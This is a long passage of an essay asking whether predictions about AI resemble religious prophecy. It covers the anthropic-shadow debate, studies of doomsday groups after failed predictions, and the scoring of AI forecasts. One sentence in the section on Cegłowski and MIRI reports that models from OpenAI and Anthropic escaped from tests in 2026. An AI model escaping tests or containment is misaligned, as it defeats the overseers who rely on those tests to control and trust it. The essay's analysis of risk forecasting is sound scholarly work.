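On this view, people stretch the modest, legitimate belief that knowledge accumulates into a belief that history is heading for a final goal, because the larger belief meets a religious need. Moynihan cites Bertrand Russell, an atheist who lamented that the eventual death of the universe would make all human effort pointless. Moynihan suggests that only someone who still half expected eternity would feel cheated by that prospect.

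Blumenberg's distinction is more useful than Löwith's charge for sorting claims about AI, because a single essay can contain both kinds of claim. The claim that AI will find treatments for many cancers answers a question that doctors would ask in any culture, but the claim that a well-behaved superintelligence will settle every disagreement and bring history to its best possible end answers one that religion taught people to ask. Moynihan finds this second hope among some people who worry about AI safety, and thinks it dangerous because it could tempt them to impose one answer on the whole future. The claim about superintelligence needs far more evidence than the claim about cancer, though its religious origin does not show that it is false.

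Moynihan also finds old parallels for the fears. Medieval theologians such as William of Ockham imagined a God of unlimited power, and distinguished the way God had chosen to act from everything God could have done. Moynihan compares this with the distinction between an AI that shares human interests and one that does not. He still insists that the risks from AI are real, and notes that opponents accuse climate scientists of secular religion too. When critics make that accusation against well-tested science as readily as against speculation, it gives listeners little help in telling the two apart.

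### Apocalypse and extinction

In a 2020 book on the history of the idea that humanity might die out, Moynihan distinguishes apocalypse from extinction. An apocalypse completes the moral order of the universe, because justice is done and history turns out to have had a meaning. Extinction, which Moynihan writes "heralds only the ending of sense", removes the only beings known to care about justice, while the physical universe continues.

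A longing for a meaningful end would explain belief in an apocalypse and some of the hopes for superintelligence, but extinction does not satisfy that longing. A critic needs to identify another motive for believing in extinction, such as a wish for attention or for a part in great events, and show evidence that it influences the belief.

The distinction is clearer between ideas than between people. Moynihan later decided that he had overstretched the idea of extinction in the book's conclusion, where he wrote that intelligence might have a cosmic duty to triumph over nature. He now thinks the idea of existential risk is "treacherously well-shaped" for filling the gaps that religion has left. Someone who expects extinction can still find meaning in belonging to the generation that must prevent it. That person could check their estimate of the danger by imagining that someone else had the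 heroic role. If the danger then seems smaller, their estimate depended partly on having that role themselves.

### Counting failed doomsdays

Many sceptics argue that people have predicted the end of the world for thousands of years and that every prediction so far has failed. This record does count against the next prediction, because it shows that false alarms are common. But nobody would survive to record a correct forecast of extinction, so any list of past extinction forecasts will contain only failures. If the inhabitants of 1,000 planets each received one extinction warning, and half the warnings were right, historians on the 500 surviving planets would all report that such warnings always fail.

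This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises because the observed cases are not a fair sample. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom modelled this effect for natural disasters in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010). Suppose a supervolcano has an even chance of erupting in a given million years, and humanity would survive an eruption only one time in ten. Out of 20 possible histories, ten have no eruption, one has an eruption that people survive, and nine have an eruption that kills everyone. Only eleven histories still have geologists, and only one of those includes an eruption. The true chance of an eruption is 1 in 2, which is 5.5 times the 1 in 11 that the survivors' record suggests.

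The gap grows as the event becomes deadlier. For events certain to wipe out humanity, Ćirković and colleagues concluded that "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates". They called the unobservable part of the past the anthropic shadow. If a 100-kilometre asteroid had struck Earth within the last million years, nobody would be here to find the crater, so the lack of one does not by itself show that such asteroids are rare.

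Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replied that this reasoning ignores the evidence that survival provides. Suppose people look back over eleven periods of a million years and find one eruption, which humanity survived. If the chance of an eruption were 1 in 2 per period, the probability of this history would be about 0.05 percent. If the chance were 1 in 11, it would be about 3.9 percent, or 72 times as high. The one-in-ten chance of surviving the eruption lowers both figures by the same factor, so it does not affect the comparison. These people should therefore believe that the chance of an eruption is about 1 in 11 per period, just as they would if the volcano were harmless. Thomas agrees that survivors tend to have unusually quiet pasts, but long survival is also evidence that eruptions are rare, and the two effects cancel in the full calculation.

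Thomas also asks whether it matters that the survivors could only have seen a history in which they survived. In one of his examples, a Martian called Jill studies the history of Earth. Jill would exist whatever happened there, so survival doesn't skew the evidence Jill sees, and Jill can treat the eruptions like a series of coin flips. Thomas sees no reason why Jack, an Earthling with the same records, should read them differently.

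An earlier forum essay, *Against Anthropic Shadow*, tests the idea with Russian roulette. A player chooses at random between a gun that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000, pulls the trigger and survives. The player now has a reason to keep the same gun for a second round, which would not be true if survival carried no information. Someone who plans to keep the gun has about an even chance of living through both rounds, compared with about one chance in 1,000 for someone who plans to switch.

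A weaker form of the shadow may remain. According to the same essay, the argument works if the universe has many inhabited planets and if people regard themselves as a random sample of only those observers who live at the same point in their planet's history. Nobody knows how to define "the same point" for alien species. Rose (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, a forum post about Thomas's paper, was more than 80 percent confident of ending up in full agreement with Thomas. In the discussion below the post, Lukas Finnveden worked through a case with two planets, where people start by considering a catastrophe risk of 1 in 2 per period and a risk of 1 in 10 equally likely. After they survive one period, a plain calculation lowers the probability of the higher risk from 50 percent to about 36 percent. If they instead reason as though they were drawn at random from all observers, it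 falls to 38.5 percent, so the shadow changes the result by less than three percentage points in this example.

The remaining puzzle is closer to the Doomsday Argument. If trillions of people were still to be born, a person picked at random from everyone who will ever live would probably be born later than us, so our living now suggests that fewer are coming. *Apocalypse Now?* uses this argument to put the annual risk of global catastrophe above 0.2 percent. A constant annual risk of 0.2 percent would come to about 18 percent over a century. Critics object that the answer depends on which observers we count as ones we could have been. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, argue that this choice does not affect the substantive conclusions if the group is large enough. *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026), a paper on the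 interpretation of quantum physics, describes a more basic dispute over whether our existence is evidence or should be assumed from the start.

Some writers still build on the anthropic shadow. In *A Pin and a Balloon*, Turchin (2022) infers from it that humanity probably lives in a world where a sterilising catastrophe is long overdue and small human actions could set it off. If Thomas is right, that inference loses its main support.

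Thomas's argument also strengthens the sceptic's case from failed doomsdays. If ten independent extinction warnings had each had an even chance of being right, humanity would have had only one chance in 1,024 of surviving all ten. The survivors therefore have good reason to distrust such warnings, even though nobody would have been left to record one that came true.

### Which past cases belong on the list

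It is hard to decide which past warnings are of the same kind as warnings about AI. A reference class is the set of past cases used to estimate the probability of a new one, and different classes give very different estimates. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for short records, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the count. After 100 failed predictions and no successes, it gives the next prediction about a 1 percent chance of coming true. After only three failures, it gives 20 percent. Someone who compares AI warnings with every recorded prophecy of the end of the world will therefore get something like 1 percent, while someone who uses only scientists' warnings about a technology they were building themselves will have few cases and get something closer to 20 percent.

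In a good reference class, the cases share the causes that matter to the outcome. No superintelligence existed in the past, so neither humanity's long survival nor the failure of medieval prophecies directly measures how dangerous one would be. Survival is better evidence about natural hazards, because people have always been exposed to them. Thomas discusses a calculation by Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall based on humanity's 200,000 years of existence. Surviving that long is about a million times more likely if the annual extinction risk is 1 in 100 million than if it is 7 in 100,000.

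A short record is much weaker evidence. If nuclear weapons had carried a 1 percent risk of extinction every year, humanity would still have had a 45 percent chance of lasting eighty years. Surviving that long therefore favours zero risk over a 1 percent annual risk by only about 2 to 1. Forecasts about AI are better compared with earlier AI forecasts, including hopeful ones, whose measured record is separate from that of prophets.

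### The view from outside

The web developer Maciej Cegłowski's talk *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016) makes the best-known case for judging AI warnings by the people who give them. It opens with physicists at Los Alamos in 1945, who wondered whether the first atomic bomb might set the atmosphere on fire by starting a self-sustaining fusion reaction in nitrogen. They calculated that the margin of safety was satisfactory. Cegłowski called the concern legitimate and said the physicists could trust their answer because they understood the laws involved. Nobody has comparable laws for superintelligence, so confident reassurance is as hard to justify as confident alarm.

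Cegłowski offered eleven objections to the argument for superintelligence itself. One was that great intelligence does not guarantee control, since Stephen Hawking could not have talked a cat into a carrier. He also argued that even a listener who could not fault the argument should hesitate. In his example, visitors in funny robes come to the door and announce that a UFO will arrive in two years. A listener taking what Cegłowski called the inside view weighs their arguments and, after an hour, finds them irrefutable. A listener taking the outside view notices that the visitors live in a remote compound and speak in unison, and concludes that they belong to a cult.

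He cited in support the blogger Scott Alexander, who had found one crank history after another convincing, although they contradicted each other, and had stopped trusting the feeling of being convinced. The arithmetic used for a warning also applies to that feeling. Suppose a listener is persuaded nine times in ten when a startling claim is true. If the same listener is persuaded six times in ten when the claim is false, then being persuaded should raise a 5 percent belief to only about 7 percent. If the listener is persuaded by false claims just one time in ten, the belief should rise to 32 percent. Listeners differ in how reliably they tell true claims from false ones, so two people who hear the same good argument can reasonably come away with different beliefs.

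Cegłowski called belief in superintelligence "Religion 2.0". He said that its machine has the attributes of God, that its followers say everyone must act now, and that "of course, they need money". He also counted four routes to immortality in the belief system, from medical nanotechnology to a backup copy kept by whoever runs the simulation we may live in. These promises of immortality give more reason to doubt the salvation narrative than the warnings. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) repeated the comparison to religion almost ten years after his talk, along with his complaint that AI risk can't be studied by experiment.

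In a point-by-point reply, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) accepted that a crankish appearance is some evidence against an idea, but said it matters much less once a listener has examined the arguments. MIRI pointed out that many people have wrongly believed they could fly, but anyone who bet against the Wright brothers for that reason would have lost. Physics and engineering were a better guide. MIRI added that religion and medicine both promise to heal the sick, and that people can tell them apart only by looking at the arguments and the results.

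MIRI had an obvious interest in the answer, and its reply works only for listeners who can judge the arguments, which Alexander worried he could not do. Someone with no training in the subject may do better to give the visitors' robes some weight, while an engineer who can check an aeroplane's design should give them almost none. The same caution applies to persuasive sceptics. Cegłowski told a funny story about a joke-telling robot that makes humanity laugh itself to death, and said openly that it was meant to "vaccinate" the audience against the argument for superintelligence.

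In 2016 Cegłowski complained, fairly, that AI risk was "completely inaccessible to experiment given our current technology", and MIRI admitted in its reply that the difficulty of testing predictions about advanced AI was "a huge problem". Some of these predictions can now be tested. In the summer of 2026, for example, models from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from tests. People can weigh results like these without first deciding whether those who report them resemble a cult.

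## What groups did when a predicted end did not come

Since the 1950s, most studies of groups whose predictions failed have not found that members believed more firmly afterwards. Many people expect that reaction from the robed visitors in Cegłowski's story when the UFO fails to arrive, largely because of one book, *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. Archival research has since undermined the book's account of events. If people generally did believe more firmly after a failed prediction, missed dates would do little to change the minds of those who predict superintelligence.

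### Dorothy Martin and the flood of 1954

Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, believed that extraterrestrials sent her messages by guiding her hand as she wrote. In 1954 she announced that a flood would devastate North America on December 21 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers the day before. Her most important followers were Charles Laughead, a physician at Michigan State University's health centre, and his wife Lillian. Festinger, his colleagues and several paid observers joined the group by pretending to be believers.

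Festinger and his colleagues wanted to test an early version of the theory of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with each other or with the facts. Someone who has given up a job for a prophecy cannot easily admit that it was wrong, but cannot deny that the flood never came. Winning converts can ease the discomfort, because a belief seems more credible when more people share it. They expected believers to seek converts under five conditions. Believers had to be deeply convinced, have taken steps that were hard to undo, and have support from one another. The prediction had to be specific enough to fail, and its failure had to be undeniable.

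By their account, events went as they had expected. The saucers missed several appointments, and early on December 21 Martin wrote down a new message saying that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. Members who had turned away most reporters now telephoned reporters with the news. The book suggested that the same process might explain why the followers of Jesus spread their faith after the crucifixion.

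### What the researchers' own notes show

Kelly (2025), in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, compared this account with UFO magazines from the period and with the researchers' notes, some of which came from a newly unsealed box of Festinger's papers. The argument of *When Prophecy Fails* depends on the group having done little recruiting before December 21. But Martin's messages had told her in the spring to "spread the news, tell the story", and Laughead wrote to more than fifty editors and publishers in August. The magazine *Roundhouse* printed his letter in September and a sequel in October, although the book reports that apparently none of the recipients printed it. Riecken's own notes from December 18 mention "a great deal of proselytizing".

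Kelly also found that the book describes similar events differently depending on when they happened. In early December, a salesman of cemetery plots visited Martin's house, and she and a follower explained the prophecy to him for over an hour. On December 18, after the saucers had failed to arrive when expected, Martin lectured an Air Force sergeant for an hour and a half. The book places the first conversation in a period of little recruiting but uses the second to illustrate the group's technique for winning converts.

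An observer who arrived on Christmas Day saw no sign of recruiting, and the group soon dissolved despite the new message. In 1955 Martin told the editor of a UFO magazine that she had not really expected the saucers to pick her up physically. Within two years she told an Arizona newspaper that nobody could know when a cataclysm would come. She later taught new students under the name Sister Thedra. Her followers collected her teachings in 24 volumes, none of which contains a defense of the 1954 prediction or of the message that explained its failure.

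The researchers also influenced what they were observing. Martin called Riecken "Brother Henry" and told him shortly before the flood date that he was God's favourite son. When the saucers failed to come, Martin offered a first explanation, which Riecken mocked as "pretty dense" before walking out. Laughead followed him outside, where Riecken said he was losing his faith and asked for help. Laughead gave a speech that included the words "I can't afford to doubt", which Riecken took as confirmation of the theory. Riecken then went back in and announced that his doubts were gone. Martin brightened and wrote the message about the cancelled flood.

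Other observers did similar things. Elizabeth Williams told the Laugheads that she had dreamed of a luminous man who rescued her from a flood, and Martin took this as independent confirmation of the prophecy. When a psychologist came to check on the Laugheads' children, Williams urged her to stop the investigation. The group was small enough for such behaviour to matter. Discover magazine estimated that its real core was perhaps ten people, at least four of them investigators.

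Most of this interference pushed members towards belief, so the group's collapse is especially hard to reconcile with the theory. But the group was also under heavy outside pressure. Martin fled Chicago because she feared the authorities would commit her to a mental hospital, and the Laugheads were fighting for custody of their children. Festinger and his colleagues blamed these troubles for the end of the movement, and nobody can tell how long it would have lasted otherwise.

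### Objections to Kelly

In The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, Aaron Gulyas, a historian of UFO and conspiracy beliefs, responded to Kelly's findings. He accepted that the original study had ethical problems but thought Kelly's focus on recruiting was narrow, since Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFOs after the prophecy failed. He also doubted that the study's flaws much weakened the concept of cognitive dissonance, which covers far more than failed prophecies.

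Kelly answers the point about UFOs. Festinger and his colleagues never argued that Christians who had wrongly expected Jesus to return in 1844 should have given up Christianity, so by their own standard a general belief in aliens does not count as clinging to a failed prophecy. This weakens the book's case, but it leaves out that Martin gave up the date and went on trusting the source that had supplied it, which matters for judging how people learn from failure. Melton (1985), in *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation*, quotes a message she produced in 1985, thirty years later, which again warned of raging floods.

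Kelly's word "recanted" is also a little strong. Martin's comment about not being physically picked up and Laughead's suggestion that "maybe it was our spirits that were lifted" both reinterpret the prediction instead of admitting that it was wrong. Kelly found no record of a formal recantation by either of the Laugheads. The notes also don't fully support Kelly's claim that the researchers knew their central claims were false. The researchers knew about the early recruiting and their own interference, but they may have persuaded themselves that neither mattered. Even so, the group was recruiting before the date and fell apart soon after, so the case can't support the claim that failure made a quiet group start looking for converts.

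### Two groups that went into shelters

In 1962, Jane Allyn Hardyck and Marcia Braden published the first attempt to repeat the finding, a study of a Pentecostal group whose prophet had led it to expect a nuclear war. *When The Bombs Drop* (Balch, Farnsworth and Wilkins, 1983) summarises what happened. Of the 135 people who entered fallout shelters, 103 stayed underground for 42 days, until the prophet told them to come out. They said that God had been testing their faith and using them to warn an apathetic world. According to Melton, they also reread their recorded prophecies and decided that none had predicted an imminent attack. They still expected a war, but they made no effort to win converts, despite many chances to do so.

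Kelly cites this study as finding neither lasting conviction nor recruiting. But Balch and Melton both report that the members' faith held, so the study counts only against the theory's prediction about recruiting. The evidence that their faith held is not very strong, however, because Hardyck and Braden relied on interviews after the event. Balch and colleagues found in their own research that members often misremembered or misreported how they had reacted.

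Balch, Farnsworth and Wilkins, of the University of Montana, studied a small group that had split from the Baha'i Faith and followed Leland Jensen, a chiropractor in Missoula. Jensen predicted that a nuclear war would begin at 5:55 p.m. on April 29, 1980, and kill a third of humanity within an hour, and that a thousand years of peace would start in 2000. About 150 people in four states planned to enter shelters. The researchers joined in the group's activities for about a month beforehand, with Jensen's permission, and waited with believers in three of the shelters. They judged that the group met all five of Festinger's conditions.

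When the predicted time of 5:55 passed, people in the largest shelter said almost nothing about it. Around 8:30 many of them went out to a restaurant, where nobody mentioned the bombs. Jensen moved the date to May 7 and then to May 22 or 23, and later admitted to "grasping at straws". On May 16 he urged his followers to teach as never before and offered them a box of his books to hand out, but nobody took one. Attendance at the group's regular feasts in Missoula fell from about 80 on the eve of the predicted war to 36 in mid-May and 11 in late September, though some of the 80 were friends and relatives who had never been committed.

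Many believers kept their faith in Jensen but lost their enthusiasm. Six months later the researchers could find only four people in the Missoula group who had stopped believing in him, but almost all the believers in Arkansas, Colorado and Wyoming had stopped. Balch and colleagues thought this group reacted differently from earlier ones because Jensen's followers were scattered, he was slow to offer an explanation, and they never had to defend their belief together in front of reporters. The Pentecostals had an intercom between their shelters and faced the press as a group. Martin's followers, the other group in the comparison, were together in one house when she explained the failure within hours. But Kelly's evidence makes them a poor example of how a quick explanation preserves belief.

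### Twenty dates in fifteen years

Jensen's group was still setting dates in the 1990s, which gave researchers a rare chance to see the effect of repeated failure. In *Fifteen Years of Failed Prophecy*, Balch, Domitrovich and colleagues (1997) counted twenty specific predictions up to 1995. Jensen announced that Halley's comet would strike the earth in 1986, and his deputy Neal Chase made eighteen predictions of smaller disasters, mostly that a terrorist's nuclear bomb would destroy New York.

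The two leaders behaved much as Festinger would have expected. They sent out press releases before and after each date and always had an explanation. Chase had predicted that New York would be bombed on November 29, 1992. When terrorists attacked the World Trade Center with an ordinary bomb three months later, Chase found a Bible verse that he thought explained the delay. In October 1994, after several more failures, he claimed "a 100 percent track record".

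Ordinary members reacted differently. In 1980 they had built shelters, sometimes running up large debts, but they made hardly any preparations for the comet. Before it was due, some were saying that God might be testing them or that Jensen was only human. In the 1990s longtime members largely ignored the dates. A former vice president of the group's council told the researchers that members had been "desensitized" and that people would be shocked if a prediction came true. By 1996 the researchers found just one member who still put much weight on the predictions.

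Members had found other reasons to stay, including a choir, a television show and many council meetings. Those who left in the 1990s mostly left over doctrinal quarrels or the council's interference in their private lives. Someone who read only the press releases would have thought belief was as strong as ever, and someone who knew only that the group still existed might have thought so too. The researchers had to spend time with members to learn that most no longer took the dates seriously.

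### Jehovah's Witnesses

Jehovah's Witnesses are the best-known example of a movement that has survived failed predictions of the end. In the 1960s the Watch Tower Society, their governing organisation, hinted that the world would end in 1975. Christianity Today's *Do Jehovah’s Witnesses Still Hold to Their 1984 Doomsday Deadline?* (1984) reported that the society still expected the end before the generation alive in 1914 died out. Gary Botting, a Witness since childhood, told the magazine that some people who might have left were "hedging their bets" in case the society was right.

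The movement survived, but its members did not recruit harder after predictions failed. Kelly cites Joseph Zygmunt's 1970 review of the Witnesses' history, which found that they made less effort to win converts after such failures. Kelly also cites a 1989 study by Richard Singelenberg, which found that the failure of the 1975 prophecy harmed recruiting among Dutch Witnesses.

Chryssides (2010), in *How Prophecy Succeeds*, objects to counting failures at all, because he argues that the Watch Tower Society does not regard prophecy as prediction that can fail. He traces four periods in which the society calculated the last days differently. He may be describing the society's own view accurately, but the fall in recruiting after 1975 suggests that the missed date mattered to some members.

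### Why the survivors are easier to find

Two influential reviews spread the idea that religious groups usually survive failed prophecies. Melton wrote that "within religious groups, prophecy seldom fails", meaning that members rarely conclude that a prophecy has failed. They decide that the promised event happened invisibly, which Melton called spiritualization. They also restore their confidence by meeting, praying and encouraging one another. Melton rejected Festinger's claim about recruiting, which he thought no later study had confirmed.

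Melton's best example is the Millerites, an American movement of about 50,000 people whose leader, William Miller, calculated that Christ would return in 1843 and then moved the date twice, both times to 1844. Miller eventually confessed his error. But Hiram Edson, a believer in New York State, concluded that on the last date Christ had entered the inner part of a temple in heaven instead of leaving it to come to earth. The people who accepted this became the Seventh-day Adventists. Believers can reinterpret hopeful predictions in the same way. The Universal Link, a loose network of spiritual groups, expected a visible event to begin a new age by Christmas 1967, and when nothing happened, some members announced that cosmic energies had arrived unseen.

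In the other review, published in 1999, Lorne Dawson warned against relying on Martin's group, partly because so many of its members were undercover researchers, but he still concluded that many groups survive. Kelly rechecked both reviews and found serious mistakes. Of the five groups Melton cited as survivors, two disintegrated immediately, one lost many members, and Kelly could not verify what became of another. Dawson had counted a Canadian group, the Institute of Applied Metaphysics, as a survivor even though, according to his own source, it no longer existed.

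*Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (Kelly, 2025) argues that research on failed prophecies suffers from survivorship bias, because researchers miss the groups that disappeared. Suppose 100 groups each predict the end of the world, and 80 of them dissolve within a year. A scholar who looks for them twenty years later might find all 20 survivors, which have buildings, newsletters and members to interview, but only 5 of the dissolved groups. The scholar would conclude that 80 percent of groups survive, when the true figure is 20 percent. Kelly argues that even in the published cases, despite this bias, the most common outcome is that the group ends.

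Groups that attracted attention before their date passed are better evidence, because nobody chose them for having survived. Martin's group dissolved, Jensen's shrank and lost its enthusiasm, and the Pentecostals, whom reporters watched as they built their shelters, kept their faith at least for a time. There is no good evidence that ordinary members of any of the three recruited more afterward. But three cases are very few, and reporters tend to notice the strangest groups.

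A group that broke up after a failed prophecy may also have done so for other reasons. Kelly points out that many flying-saucer clubs of the 1950s lasted only a few months even without a failed prophecy. None of these studies compared groups that set a date with similar groups that did not, which would be necessary to measure the effect of failure.

Kelly also found that groups do better after a failure if they base their prophecies on a widely accepted authority, such as the Bible, than if they rely on a leader's private revelations. This fits the Adventists and the Witnesses. A believer who miscalculated from scripture can blame the calculation and still trust the scripture, but a follower of a medium has much less reason to keep believing.

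### How far this applies to AI forecasts

These cases give no reason to expect that people who hope for or fear superintelligence will become more certain about it when a predicted date passes. The case of Jensen's group suggests that the people who made a prediction may defend it long after their followers have lost interest. So a critic who sees a prominent forecaster explain away a missed prediction, one mark of treating a claim as prophecy, learns little about what everyone else in the field believes.

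The comparison is also weak in other ways. Most of the groups that researchers observed closely had at most a few hundred members, a single leader and a single date. People who study AI risk disagree about dates and probabilities, and many would still have research to do if a particular forecast failed. Festinger's theory also applies only to predictions that undeniably fail, and a forecast that gives an event a 20 percent chance is not disproved if the event doesn't happen.

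The emotional stakes differ too. Martin's followers had expected to be rescued and Jensen's had expected to help build God's kingdom, so they were disappointed when nothing happened. People who expect AI to kill everyone would presumably be relieved to be wrong, though they might also lose standing or the cause that gave their work purpose. Someone who had counted on AI to cure ageing by a certain year would be more like Martin's followers.

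A forecast spread over many dates loses little credibility after one quiet year, but it can lose more as quiet years accumulate. Suppose one forecaster gives an AI disaster a 20 percent chance every year and another gives it 1 percent. Ten years without a disaster have a probability of about 11 percent under the higher estimate and 90 percent under the lower one, which makes them about 8 times as likely under the lower estimate. A listener who at first found the two equally credible should now give the higher one only about an 11 percent chance of being right.

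Chase avoided that kind of loss by saying he didn't care whether the New York bombing came "today, tomorrow, or next year". Some AI forecasters have already moved their dates. A forecaster who still put the chance of disaster at 20 percent after ten years without one would need to give listeners a reason, such as evidence that AI had only just become capable of causing a disaster.

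## How forecasts of AI progress and risk have scored

Over the past few years, most forecasters have underestimated AI progress. If hype distorted people's judgment, those who believed it would have made the opposite error and expected AI to improve faster than it did. Similarly, if stories of doom distorted judgment, believers would have expected more danger than appeared, but there is much less evidence about how forecasts of danger have scored. Nobody can yet score a forecast of extinction or of a world without disease.

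### Dates for human-level AI

Some early forecasters expected AI to advance faster than it did. Good, for example, thought an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not before 2000. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala 2012) examined how common such errors were, using 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for a machine with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each of these predictions to a single year, usually the midpoint of a range or the year to which the forecaster gave even odds. He and Sotala expected poor results, because experts judge best when they quickly learn whether they were right, and people who predict human-level AI rarely find out at all.

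The predicted dates disagreed widely, often by fifty years. Thirty-four of the 95 predictions fell between 16 and 25 years after the forecaster wrote. That distance is convenient because it makes present work on AI seem important but leaves the forecaster little risk of being proved wrong before retirement. Fifteen predictions had already failed by 2012, and they clustered at about the same distance as the others. The pattern is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't show that all the dates were wrong. A forecaster who looked that far ahead in 2010 named a year between 2026 and 2035.

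Critics who see AI as a religion make the more specific claim that people expect the technology to arrive just in time to save them from death. Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired*, named this the Maes-Garreau law in 2007. According to AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law*, it goes back to Pattie Maes of MIT, who looked up people who had publicly predicted mind uploading. She compared each person's predicted date with the year that person would turn seventy and found that they matched, but nobody kept the data.

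Armstrong and Sotala tested the law on 55 predictions of human-level AI for which they could estimate how long the forecaster would live. Only twelve, or 22 percent, fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. AI Impacts compared forecasters' ages with their expected waiting times in a later version of the same collection. If forecasters had chosen dates so that AI would arrive before they died, older ones should have expected it much sooner than younger ones, but the correlation was −0.017, or practically zero. This is good evidence that most of these forecasters did not choose their dates out of fear of death. But Maes may still have been right about uploading, because uploading is supposed to save people from dying and human-level AI does not do so by itself.

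The paper's best-known conclusion, that experts predicted no differently from anyone else, rested on a spreadsheet mistake. Grace (2016) noticed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the published data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column recording how each prediction was justified, and they agreed that this was an error. Good, Moravec and Kurzweil each appeared in the comparison as an expert in one entry and a non-expert in another.

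Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by occupation. Among people working specifically on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the full range of human abilities, 54 percent of predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead. The figure was 47 percent for futurists, 27 percent for other AI researchers and 13 percent for everyone else. AGI researchers may expect AGI soon because they know more about it, or they may have chosen the field because they already held that view. The data are too sparse to separate these explanations, but they show that asking only AGI researchers yields earlier dates than asking the whole field.

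### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Old predictions of human-level AI contain little about how dangerous people thought it would be, and they seldom include probabilities. Participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament were asked for both. The tournament ran from June to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, people who had made accurate short-range forecasts in earlier tournaments. The others were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change or existential risk in general.

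*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) outlines the procedure. Participants first made forecasts on their own, then discussed them in groups of only superforecasters or only experts. The organisers later merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, let them argue, and asked everyone to forecast again. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the work.

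Nobody can collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction, so the organisers rewarded arguments that persuaded people and accurate guesses about what other participants would forecast. A catastrophe meant an event that killed at least a tenth of humanity within five years. Extinction meant the world's population falling below 5,000, according to Scott Alexander's commentary *The Extinction Tournament* on Astral Codex Ten. These were the median estimates, and the AI row gives only the AI experts' answers.

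| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts and superforecasters came closest to agreeing on nuclear war and disagreed most about AI, where the experts' estimate was about eight times the superforecasters'. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that, after months of debate, neither side had materially changed the other's views. They consider this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence as probability theory requires, but less so if people look for support for what they already think when the risk of being proven wrong is remote.

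Other results give some support to critics who suspect that fear distorts judgment. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, where forecasts could soon be checked. They also overestimated how worried other people were. Participants who were best at guessing others' forecasts tended to give lower probabilities of disaster. Those who rated AI as more dangerous also tended to give higher estimates for pandemics and nuclear war, which could reflect a general sense that the world is fragile.

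A forecaster who puts the risk of extinction at nearly zero is as safe from correction as one who puts it at 25 percent. Because the outcome is so far off, both can believe what they like. Guessing other people's opinions is a different skill from predicting what AI will do. A belief that the world is fragile may be correct.

The makeup of the expert group is a bigger problem. Readers of the full report pointed out, in the discussion below the Forecasting Research Institute announcement, that 42 percent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. The effective altruism movement gives unusual attention to extinction. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with about a fifth of the superforecasters. If experts who already worried about extinction were more likely to sign up and stay, the 3 percent figure is higher than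 a fair sample of experts would have given.

The superforecasters had weaknesses too. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster quoted in Astral Codex Ten, reported meeting nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning and thought the 59 questions spread the discussion too thin. He wrote that many superforecasters suspected recent progress was the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments. They were using AI's long record of overpromising as a reference class, which led them to underestimate the progress that followed.

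### When the two sides argued for longer

In a follow-up project, the same research group brought together 22 people from two camps, one of which initially put the risk from AI by 2100 at 25 percent and the other at 0.1 percent. Ezra Karger, an economist who helped run both studies, described the results in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). He judged that the participants came to understand one another's arguments, but even after perhaps 50 to 100 hours each on the subject, they had hardly converged.

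The researchers also looked for events before 2030 that would bring the camps together. They asked participants how much each possible event would change their minds, then calculated how much the gap should shrink. Finding out whether the most informative event had happened would, on average, close only about one percentage point of the 25-point gap. If participants answered honestly, most of the disagreement will remain after the next few years of evidence.

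Little of the gap came from doubts about the technology. The sceptics gave a 90 percent chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in at least 95 percent of economically relevant areas, and the worried camp gave 88 percent. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics saw a 30 percent chance of a very bad outcome from AI, compared with 40 percent in the other camp. That question covered more than extinction, including the death of half of humanity together with a large fall in wellbeing, so the figures aren't directly comparable with the risk forecasts for 2100. Still, many of these sceptics thought the danger was real but distant. It would be inaccurate to describe them as believing in a safe future, just as it is inaccurate to call someone a "doomer" who sees a 75 percent chance that AI goes well.

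### The first 38 results

By mid-2025, events had settled 38 of the tournament's questions, and the organisers published the scores. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities each group gave to four AI results that came true. Three were scores on standard tests: MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) and QuALITY (understanding of long passages). The fourth was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

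| Result that occurred | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

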